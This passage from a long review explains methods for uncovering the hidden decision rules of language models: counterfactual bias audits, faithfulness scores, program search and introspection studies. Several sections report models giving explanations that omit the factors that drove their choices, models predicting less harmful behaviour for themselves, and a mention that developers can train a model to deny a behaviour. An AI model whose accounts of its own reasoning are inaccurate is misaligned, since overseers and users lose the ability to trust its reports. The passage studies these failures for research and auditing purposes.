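A counterfactual pair is useful only if nothing else that matters changes with the factor. GPT-5.2 rejected 235 of 556 factors for failing this requirement, including 65% of those for hiring. For example, GPT-4.1-mini couldn't shorten a résumé without deleting achievements. When it changed the prestige of a candidate's university, it often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a lower degree from a community college. The check removes factors that are hard to isolate, whether or not they influence the model, so this method would never report even a strong preference for long résumés.

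Some flawed pairs probably still get through. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a holiday to relax and have a great time, while the formal applicant wants a "much-needed" holiday with his family. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal applicant's loan, but the mention of family could have influenced the decision as much as the tone.

A clean edit can also be hard to interpret. QwQ-32B's preference for fluent Spanish might reflect a preference for language skills or for Hispanic candidates. The researchers added other languages to the résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This fits a preference for Hispanic candidates better, but each test used only 200 pairs, and none of the effects passed the corrected significance threshold.

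Any edit also changes the wording, and models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, the edit had a larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests.

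McNemar's test avoids part of this problem, because random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out. It doesn't help if rewriting pushes decisions in one direction, as it might if GPT-4.1-mini polished the prose whenever it added a qualification. *RATE* (2024) proposes comparing a rewrite with a second rewrite that reverses the change, instead of with the original, so that both contain similar side effects. Arcuschin and colleagues also compare two edited versions, but one adds something and the other removes it, and these edits may have different side effects.

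### Factors that nobody proposes

The procedure can't find a factor that o3 doesn't suggest. o3 is prompted to suggest what might influence a biased person, which may be why so many of the results concern gender and race. A model might respond to something no person would care about, such as the order of the paragraphs. In the shopping experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano based its choices almost entirely on which product it viewed first.

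o3 is given the applications but not the decisions, so it can't base a theory on chance patterns in the decisions. However, this also prevents it from detecting a real pattern that looks strange.

Researchers can add their own suggestions without making the significance threshold much stricter. Testing 1,000 factors instead of 100 raises the required z-score only from about 3.5 to 4.1. The main obstacle is that each new factor needs its own edited inputs and responses.

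Even a factor that o3 can propose may not be found in every run. In five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, the procedure found a gender bias every time, but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice. A single run that misses a factor is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Deciding whether the model cited the factor

GPT-5-mini judged whether each response cited the factor. On 100 responses that two of the researchers had labelled, it agreed with their consensus 84% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly false positives, such as treating a passing mention of the loan's purpose as a reason for the decision. The procedure therefore probably discards some factors that the model being tested never gave as a reason.

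The exact threshold of 30% doesn't matter much, because only about 8% of factors had citation rates between 20% and 40% when the decision changed.

A bigger problem is that Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted a loan applicant's background but said it had no bearing on the decision. If the background did affect the decision, that statement was false, yet the procedure would discard the factor as cited. This makes sense if the aim is to find influences that a reviewer could not notice in the reasoning, but it would miss some misleading explanations.

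Each model answered each version only once, so, as in the hint experiments, some decisions probably changed by chance and lowered the citation rate. In our invented example, 355 decisions changed, 224 in the direction of the overall effect and 131 in the opposite direction. If all 131 changed by chance, about 131 of the 224 probably did too, leaving only 93 caused by religion. At Claude Sonnet 4's citation rate of 12.4%, the model would have cited religion in 44 of the 355 pairs. If all 44 were among the 93, it would have cited religion in 47% of the cases where religion changed its decision, well above the threshold.

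We don't know whether the citations were concentrated in this way. To find out, researchers could run both versions of each application many times and check the reasoning where the approval rates clearly differ. The janitor's loan would also need repeated runs, because a single pair of answers can't rule out chance.

### Confidence intervals that include zero

For 17 of the 52 biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, which normally means that chance could explain the effect. But these intervals are probably too wide, because Arcuschin and colleagues used a method for two unrelated groups, and both versions of an application describe the same applicant. For our invented counts, that method gives an interval of about 1.0 to 6.4 points, while accounting for the pairing gives 2.3 to 5.2. All 52 biases passed McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, at a much stricter significance level.

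The sizes of the effects are less reliable. The researchers call them lower bounds because their strict tests exclude borderline cases. Excluding these cases may make 52 an undercount, but it tends to exaggerate the effects that pass, because a weak effect is most likely to pass when luck makes it look stronger than it is.

### Effects that disappear in the average

A factor can decide some choices and still have a small average effect. Suppose an agent chooses kettles by rating, then price, then return policy, and a researcher edits the return policy in 2,500 purchases. The policy matters only when ratings and prices both tie, which happens in 50 purchases. All 50 choices change, but the average effect is only 2 percentage points. If another 300 choices change at random, half in each direction, there are 200 changes in one direction and 150 in the other. Then z is 50/√350, or about 2.7,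 and the factor fails a test that requires a higher z. Testing only purchases where ratings and prices tie would have revealed it.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a formal tone causes 100 business loans to be approved and 100 personal loans to be rejected, z is zero.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, avoid this by measuring effects separately for each question. They use GPT-4o to identify the concepts in a question and to write versions that change or remove each one. They then run the tested model 50 times on every version. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the edit:

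D = Σ p′ ln(p′ / p)

where *p* is the original probability of each answer and *p′* is its probability after the edit. If an agent buys Kettle A 80% of the time, and hiding the ratings reduces this to 50%, the effect is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.22. The measure is never negative, so opposite effects on different questions can't cancel out. Random changes can't cancel out either, which makes the repeated runs and a comparison with paraphrases more important.

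Matton and colleagues then calculate how often the explanations mention each concept. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these rates, so it is high when a model's explanations mostly mention the concepts that affect its answers. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. One man asks for help with measurements while the other checks the oven, and the model is asked who is incompetent.

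| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| **Faithfulness score** | **0.72** | | **−0.34** | |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question couldn't be settled because it was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who asked for help. The question was no less ambiguous without that information, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the model's refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which can teach models to avoid judgments about social groups.

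GPT-3.5's score of 0.72 is high because the model cited the most influential concept, but its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which also had a large effect on its answers. With so few concepts per question, a single score can easily hide an important omission, so each concept's effect and citation rate are more informative.

Across 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this ranking could easily change with more questions. On 30 medical questions, scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but none of its explanations mentioned it.

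### Why a list of factors is not a rule

Two different rules can produce the same list of factors with the same average effects. Suppose good credit and a formal tone each raise a model's loan approval rate by 50 percentage points. The model might approve only applicants who have both, or any applicant who has either. If half of the applicants have good credit, and half of each credit group write formally, both rules produce these effects. But tone matters only for people with good credit under the first rule, and only for people with bad credit under the second. For example, someone with good credit and a casual tone gets the loan only under the second rule.

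These two rules would approve 25% and 75% of applicants, so you could tell them apart by their overall approval rates. With more factors, different rules can easily also have the same approval rate.

A researcher can separate such rules by changing two factors at once. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with 210 edited résumés and 14 job descriptions. The effect of changing one required qualification depended on the others, so adding up the separate effects would mispredict some of the model's decisions.

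Testing every combination of factors is impractical, since twenty factors that are each either present or absent form more than a million combinations. Many factors, such as income and credit score, also have more than two possible values, and a test that compares a high income with a low one doesn't show the income at which the model's decision changes.

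## Can the whole rule be recovered as a short program or a sentence?

A computer search can often find a short program that predicts an agent's choices well, but other programs may predict them equally well. Researchers can tell these programs apart by testing them on new choices where their predictions differ. A list of written principles is harder to test than a program because it often leaves out what to do when the principles conflict.

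### How program search works

A fixed list of candidate rules may leave out the right one. Program search instead creates candidates as it goes. With a record of 1,000 kettle purchases, it might work like this:

1. Start with a program that guesses.
2. Give a language model the program, its score and a description of the task, and ask for a version that predicts better.
3. Fit any adjustable numbers in the new program to part of the record.
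4. Score the program on purchases from the rest of the record.
5. Keep the best programs and return to step 2.

The search might find the rule "if the ratings differ by more than 0.1 stars, buy the higher-rated kettle; otherwise buy the cheaper one", where 0.1 is an adjustable threshold. A researcher testing only a standard list of rules would have missed this one, because it is neither take-the-best nor a weighted sum.

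Step 4 guards against a program that only memorises purchases. A program that predicts well can still be too long to understand, so most searches also favour short programs.

Some programs score well by using information from after the choice they are predicting. To rule these out, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, alter the later data and reject any program whose earlier predictions change. They also remove redundant numbers. If a program multiplies the price by *a* and then by *b*, only the product affects its predictions, so the separate values mean nothing.

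The search beat standard psychological models on three sets of human data, but the result depended on where it started. Starting from a standard model worked better than starting from an almost empty program on a planning task, but worse on learning and memory tasks. A search can therefore stop before it reaches the best program.

A search can also build a rule piece by piece. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, give a language model up to 100 labelled examples and ask for one rule. They then give more weight to the examples that the existing rules misclassify, and ask for another. On tables of data about topics such as people's income and health, the typical set had 4.5 to 13.5 rules and was about as accurate as the best conventional rule learners.

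The language model did well partly because the column names were meaningful, and its rules got worse when the researchers replaced those names with arbitrary labels. Relying on what the columns mean could be a handicap if an agent chose kettles by something no person would consider, such as the length of the product's name.

### Rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used program search to study how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The search ran on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to raise their scores.

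Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, each with a pattern that a player could exploit. One bot, for example, usually played whatever would beat the player's last move. The human data came from an earlier experiment, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. The researchers collected 90,000 choices from each of four models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did and worked out the bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, won less often as its games went on.

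The search scored each program on how well it predicted the moves and on its *Halstead effort*, an estimate of how hard code is to understand, based on the number of operations and variables. The researchers then took the simplest program whose predictions were almost as good as the best. All five programs learn which moves have paid off, predict the opponent's next move, and favour the move that beats it. They differ in the details:

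| | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the opponent's move from | How often it has played each move | How often it has played each move | What it tends to play after its last move | What it tends to play after its last two moves |
| Numbers stored for this | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Learns from moves it didn't play | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tends to repeat its own last move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

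Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models probably won more because they kept a more detailed picture of the opponent. They describe the programs as hypotheses, which may not match how the players really decide.

The difference between the models and people may partly be due to memory, because the models received the full history of the game before every move, whereas people had to remember each result. The human program is also an average fitted to everyone together. If some people tracked the opponent's last move and others played almost at random, it might not describe any individual player.

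The difference between GPT 5.1 and the Gemini models is even less certain. Their programs predicted one another's moves almost equally well, even though GPT 5.1's program stores 27 numbers about the opponent and the Gemini programs store 9. An opponent that repeats rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors would be a better test, because it can follow a rock with either rock or paper, but its last two moves always determine the next one.

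The programs also leave a lot unpredicted. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for a random guess. A flexible neural network did no better, so much of what remains may be randomness in the model's play.

### Several programs for the same answer

A program that reproduces an answer exactly may not be the program that produced it. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

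The researchers gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle and a wrong answer, and asked it to change up to eight lines so that the program produced that answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing a couple of mismatched cells in larger grids. They found a matching program for 49% of the human errors and for 51–63% of the errors made by two language models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

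In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. The most common mistake matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

For each human error they could reproduce, the researchers typically found two different programs that produced it. To see how often the method finds the right one, they created 148 errors by editing correct programs. With up to three edits, the search found a program that gave the same wrong answer in all but one case, but it found the exact program they had used only about two-thirds of the time. For example, two programs can produce the same grid, in which a square's centre keeps its old colour, because one recolours only the surrounding background and the other skips the step that fills the middle.

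A few of the wrong answers came from programs that fitted every example the solver had seen. These made up 1.7% of the human errors that the method could reproduce, and 6.7% of the stronger language model's. The solver may have found another rule that the examples allowed. A researcher who infers an agent's rule from its purchases can make the same mistake.

The study also suggests that models use simpler rules when they reason less. The programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 19% shorter at high reasoning effort and 29% shorter at low effort, after adjusting for the method's tendency to shorten programs. However, the method could replace lines but not add them, so it probably missed rules that were more complicated than the correct one.

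### Testing programs where they disagree

Telling apart programs found by search also requires diagnostic items. Take-the-best and the rule with the 0.1-star threshold agree whenever the ratings differ by more than 0.1 of a star, so if every pair in the shop differs by more than that, scoring the programs on held-back purchases won't separate them. A new pair such as a 4.6-star kettle at $45 and a 4.5-star kettle at $32 would, because take-the-best buys the first and the threshold rule buys the second.

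Jagadish and colleagues built an automated cognitive scientist that includes this test in its search. It starts with two theories, each written as a program. Language models design choices for which the theories predict different answers, collect answers, and rewrite or replace the theory that does worse. Then the cycle repeats.

The researchers first tested the system on simulated choices made by one of three rules (take-the-best, tallying or a weighted sum) and gave it the other two to start with. In one run, the choices came from a weighted sum and fell between what take-the-best and tallying predicted. The system concluded that both the number of cues and their reliability mattered, and proposed a weighted sum.

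After five cycles, the better of the system's two final programs typically differed from the true rule's choice frequencies by about 5 percentage points on a separate set of items, compared with about 26 points for the starting rules. This slightly overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers used the true rule to pick the better program. The system recovered rules less accurately when the researchers replaced half or three-quarters of the choices with coin flips.

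Take-the-best and tallying appear in language models' training data, so the researchers also tested less familiar rules. The system did well on choosers that alternated between options or kept repeating one. It did poorly on a rule that used only one cue and a rule that went against the majority of cues, although its predictions improved when it ran for 20 cycles. The weakness on single-cue rules matters in ordinary cases, such as an agent that buys on rating alone.

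With human participants, who chose between products that experts had rated, the system produced a new theory. It proposed that a rise in a rating from 0 to 1 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. The researchers published their predictions in advance and recruited new people to test them:

- On items where the new theory disagreed with an older rule, people followed the new theory more often. The difference was 26 points against a weighted sum, 27 against take-the-best and 36 against tallying.
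- When one option had an advantage low on the scale and the other had an equal advantage high on the scale, people chose the first 58% of the time.
- When the researchers raised all the ratings by the same amount, people chose the favoured option slightly less often, 74.5% of the time instead of 77.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data. But the search also produced a rival theory that fitted equally well on average, in which people treat any rating above a threshold as good enough, however far above it is. With a threshold of 1, the rival also predicts the second and third results, and the first test didn't include the rival. The researchers preferred the new theory because more than half of the rival's predictions were close to 50%. A further test on items for which the two theories make different predictions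 would be more convincing.

### From a program to a sentence

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for writing possible rules as sentences, which most people would rather read than programs. A language model reads pairs of options and the choices people made between them, then proposes principles that might explain those choices. The method then checks how many of the original choices a language model can reproduce when given the principles.

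A list of principles can name the right cues without determining the choice, because it may not specify how to combine them. Suppose the list for our kettle agent is "prefer higher ratings, lower prices and longer return periods". We get Kettle B if we choose the kettle that does best on the most principles, but Kettle A if we follow the first principle that applies.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of applying principles matters, using people's preferences between chatbot responses. They applied the same principles in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by taking a majority vote of the separate principles. The two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time. The whole list matched the human choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%, where guessing would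 score 50%.

Different language models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both applied a principle, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% when a single model was checked against itself. Better-written principles raised the agreement between the list and the vote to 78%. An accuracy score therefore describes the list as applied by a particular model, and a person using the same list may predict quite different choices.

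One way to test a sentence that states a rule is to have one model write it and another apply it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow decision trees, which reach a yes-or-no answer through a series of questions such as "is the price above $40?" GPT-5.1 wrote a rule from ten of a small model's decisions. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases, and the researchers counted how many of the small model's decisions it predicted.

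Ten decisions are often too few to determine the rule. The largest trees use four facts about each case and have 16 endpoints, each with its own answer. Ten decisions can reach at most ten of these endpoints, so even someone who knew all the questions would have no evidence about at least six. Those six could have any of 2⁶ = 64 combinations of answers. A sentence that names the right four facts could therefore still predict many new cases wrongly.

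### When does a prediction become an explanation?

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that when language models explain people's decisions, researchers too easily treat a good prediction with a plausible reason attached as an explanation. (This is a different Wang from the rock-paper-scissors study.) For example, a model might predict which gamble someone will take and add that the person wanted to avoid a loss. A system that predicted the choice by one method and then made up a sensible reason would do just as well on the usual tests.

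Wang sets out four requirements for a claim to explain a decision. They apply just as well to a claim that our kettle agent follows take-the-best:

- *Say what the explanation is about.* The claim could be that rating outweighs everything else, or that the agent really checks one cue at a time. These need different evidence.
- *Rule out weaker alternatives.* A steep weighted sum might fit the same purchases, and so might a program that has picked up on the order of the page.
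- *Use evidence that suits the claim.* For a claim about a heuristic, this means choices that separate it from similar rules. For a claim about attention, it could mean hiding a cue.
- *Limit the claim to what the tests covered.* A test on kettles with one version of a model doesn't show how that model chooses a doctor.

Wang accepts that prediction is valuable by itself and objects only to calling it explanation. Prediction may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know what the agent will purchase next week, but a program that tracks only a coincidence will fail once sellers change their pages.

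Another objection is that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. Wang replies that psychologists also treat those accounts as data to check.

### Preferences that no list captures

So far we have assumed that there is a short rule to find. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of people's preferences can be captured by written criteria. They built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields from 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments of those texts, such as votes for stories, prizes for papers and decisions to accept computer code.

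For each task, they compared a full model, trained directly on the texts, with one given only the texts' scores on written criteria. A program checked the simple criteria, and a language model judged the rest. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people didn't prefer. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is a form of completeness, with guessing (an AUC of 0.5) as the baseline and the full model as the best achievable score. For votes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria capture 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, of the predictable preference.

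The criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and individual tasks varied more. On some coding tasks, the criteria missed up to 28%. Humour was surprisingly easy to put into words, with criteria such as misdirection capturing about 85% of the preference in votes on jokes.

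The researchers tried several ways to close the gap between the criteria and the full model. For the short stories, raising the number of criteria from 8 to 144 increased the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that adding more would raise it only to 0.668. Better wording, stronger judges and more flexible ways to combine the scores didn't close the gap either. Some of the full model's advantage could have come from clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. Correcting for these lowered the full model's score, but the criteria still did not account for 34–43% of the predictable preference for stories.

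Spangher and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the missing part other than tacit knowledge, which people share but can't put into words. They don't claim to have proved that tacit knowledge is the explanation. What counts as articulable also depends on the language model that judges the criteria.

These percentages describe human preferences, so they don't measure how much of an AI agent's rule we could write down. Some of the gaps may come from combining many people's tastes, since the gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment. An agent that follows take-the-best would leave no gap, because one sentence describes its rule completely. But developers train models on human judgments like these, and a model could learn a preference from them that no short list of criteria describes.

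A researcher could make the same comparison for an agent. If the best written rule predicted the agent's purchases less accurately than a flexible model trained on those purchases, the search might have missed a cue, or the purchases might depend on many small effects of wording that would take pages to list.

Even a modest gap can matter when the options are close. Spangher and colleagues had both kinds of model pick the best item from groups where people had already chosen one. When the models disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the one that used written criteria.

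## Can a model be asked what rule it follows?

Asking a model what rule it follows sometimes works. Models that had learned random preferences from examples could report them with moderate accuracy, and further training improved the reports. But when researchers ask models about their ordinary behaviour, the answers mostly describe AI assistants in general. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that follows take-the-best can report that it does.

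### Teaching a model weights it never sees

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in total. These examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights.

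The models might have learned the weights imperfectly, so the researchers had to estimate which weights they were using. They had each model make 50 new choices for every character and fitted a logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best explain the choices. As in the earlier calculations for o4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the probability of choosing option A rises with a weighted sum:

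S = w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅

Here *d* is the difference between the two options on an attribute, divided by that attribute's range. If kettle prices run from $20 to $120 and Kettle A costs $13 more than Kettle B, *d* for price is 0.13. A model that tends to turn down the more expensive kettle gets a negative weight for price. The estimated weights correlated with the characters' true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned most of the preferences.

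The researchers then showed each model new pairs of options and asked how heavily it was weighting each of the five attributes, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model had to give the weights without saying which option it would choose. The researchers averaged ten answers for each character. The correlation between the weights the model reported and the weights it actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, the same questions gave correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

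The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because every choice and every report took place in a separate conversation.

### What a correlation of 0.54 means

With a correlation of 0.54, a model's report can still often be wrong about which attribute matters most. Suppose a model reports its exact weight for 54% of attributes and a random number between −100 and 100 for the rest. If the true weights are also random numbers in that range, the correlation over many attributes is 0.54.

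The most important of the five attributes is the one with the largest weight, ignoring the sign. The model reports this weight correctly 54% of the time, and in 75% of those cases none of the other reported weights is larger, so it identifies the right attribute this way 40% of the time. In the remaining 60% of cases, the right attribute has the largest reported weight by chance one time in five, which adds 12%, for a total of 52%. The model therefore names the wrong attribute 48% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing.

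If every reported weight is somewhat off, with errors that follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means the model names the wrong attribute about two-thirds of the time. Depending on the kind of error, a buyer who asked one of these models for its main reason would get the wrong answer roughly half to two-thirds of the time.

The models may have done slightly better than this, because the researchers estimated the weights in use from only 50 choices per character. Even a perfect report wouldn't correlate perfectly with such a noisy estimate.

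### Training models to report their weights

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. They swapped the groups and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.74 lowers the share of wrongly named attributes from 48% to 30%, but if every report is somewhat off, the share is still a little over half.

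A third experiment tested preferences that the models already had. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, each with a choice to make, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. They gave the models no examples of these characters' choices, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each character would like. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

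This is encouraging because the training improved reports about preferences it hadn't covered. But these preferences weren't random, so common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports. The training might have taught the models to describe what a typical shopper wants on a scale from −100 to 100. Comparing each model's reports with another model's choices would help show how much of the improvement was specific to each model.

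### Where the report comes from

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The fine-tuning could have taught a model to choose by certain weights and, as a side effect, to report those weights. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, by Morris and Plunkett, calls this *causal bypassing*. In the kettle example, training on purchases might make an agent choose by rating and also make it more likely to write "I care about ratings". The report would be true but wouldn't depend on the rule, so it could stay the same even if later training changed how the agent buys.

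Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe their broader tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, and then asked the models to describe themselves. The models called themselves risk-seeking, although nothing in the training data described them that way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such self-descriptions require privileged access, meaning information about the model that an outsider doesn't have. Betley and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the behaviour and the description might be two separate effects of the same training.

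In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with a very small change to each model's parameters. The model trained on risky gambles described itself accurately in all its answers, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 85%. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activations had almost the same effect. This fits the cautious interpretation quite well, because one of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a vector that simply pushes the model towards the idea of risk could change both its gamble and its answer.

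A model's self-description can also change when its behaviour changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models made harmful by fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and these descriptions shifted back after further training made the models safer. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models fine-tuned on code. However, each round of training could have changed the behaviour and the description separately.

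The most direct evidence comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, who repeated the character experiment on models whose parameters they could examine. In one version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, accurate choices came long before accurate reports:

| Stage of training | Choices match the true weights | Reports match the weights in use |
|---|---|---|
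| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but never learned to report their weights accurately in the main experiment. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reported and actual weights were negatively correlated, which the researchers can't explain. In Gemma 4, another family of models, only the larger of the two sizes tested ever reported accurately, and some of its training runs produced good choices but poor reports. So a model can follow its preferences reliably and still describe them badly.

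Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 accurate reporters with 32 inaccurate ones. For each model, they measured how much each part of a small fine-tuned add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones (1 would mean identical). They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. Reproducing a given share of the effect took one-eighth to one-twelfth as many parts in the accurate reporters.

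This suggests that choices and accurate reports partly share a cause, which would not be true under causal bypassing. But the two groups overlapped, so a low similarity doesn't show that a particular model's report is unreliable.

A shared cause wouldn't mean that the model observes itself choosing, either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports in the original experiment might come from stored self-knowledge instead of from monitoring the choice as it happens. That distinction matters for theories of introspection, but less for someone buying a kettle, who mainly needs the stored knowledge to be accurate and up to date.

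### Do models know themselves better than others do?

In an earlier test of privileged access, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. They asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's.

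The advantage disappeared on a task closer to detecting hidden influences. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. The models also did badly at predicting properties of their own long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

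Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by working out its answer internally and then identifying the property it was asked about. If so, the model could predict that it would buy Kettle A without knowing why.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found little self-knowledge in a much broader test of 12 model set-ups across nine sets of behaviours. They asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when models were shown the exact test questions, but to 0.28 when they were shown the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better still, with a correlation of 0.35.

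Models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning.

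These results don't contradict the character experiment. Plunkett and colleagues trained each preference into the model with many similar examples and asked about it in almost the same format. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across varied situations, and mostly tested behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained. An agent's rule for buying kettles could resemble either case. Asking the agent might work fairly well if it learned the rule from thousands of similar purchases, but there is less reason to trust its answer if the rule came from a vast mixture of text.

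### Asked and unasked

A model may be able to report a factor but not mention it unless someone asks. In the hint experiments, researchers checked whether models mentioned a hint unprompted. Plunkett and colleagues instead named five attributes and required a number for each. An agent could mention steel bodies when explaining a purchase and still give the rating a weight of 90 when asked. Its original explanation would then have left out a factor it was able to report, and a better question would fix the problem.

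But a direct question helps only if it names the right factor. The prompt in the character experiment listed all five attributes, and each one affected the choice unless its weight happened to be close to zero. If a similar prompt listed only rating, price and returns, GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always bought the first product it viewed, could answer in full without mentioning position. Adding position to the list might not help, because the model could deny using it, as nearly everyone did in the stockings experiment. Developers can also train a model to deny a behaviour.

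In Freedman and Toni's study, models named the most influential attribute 61% of the time when asked why they chose an option. The researchers also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each difference between the options was, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute was the most influential one just as often. So asking a model why it chose something may reveal little more than asking which differences seem important.

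### Asking for the rule itself

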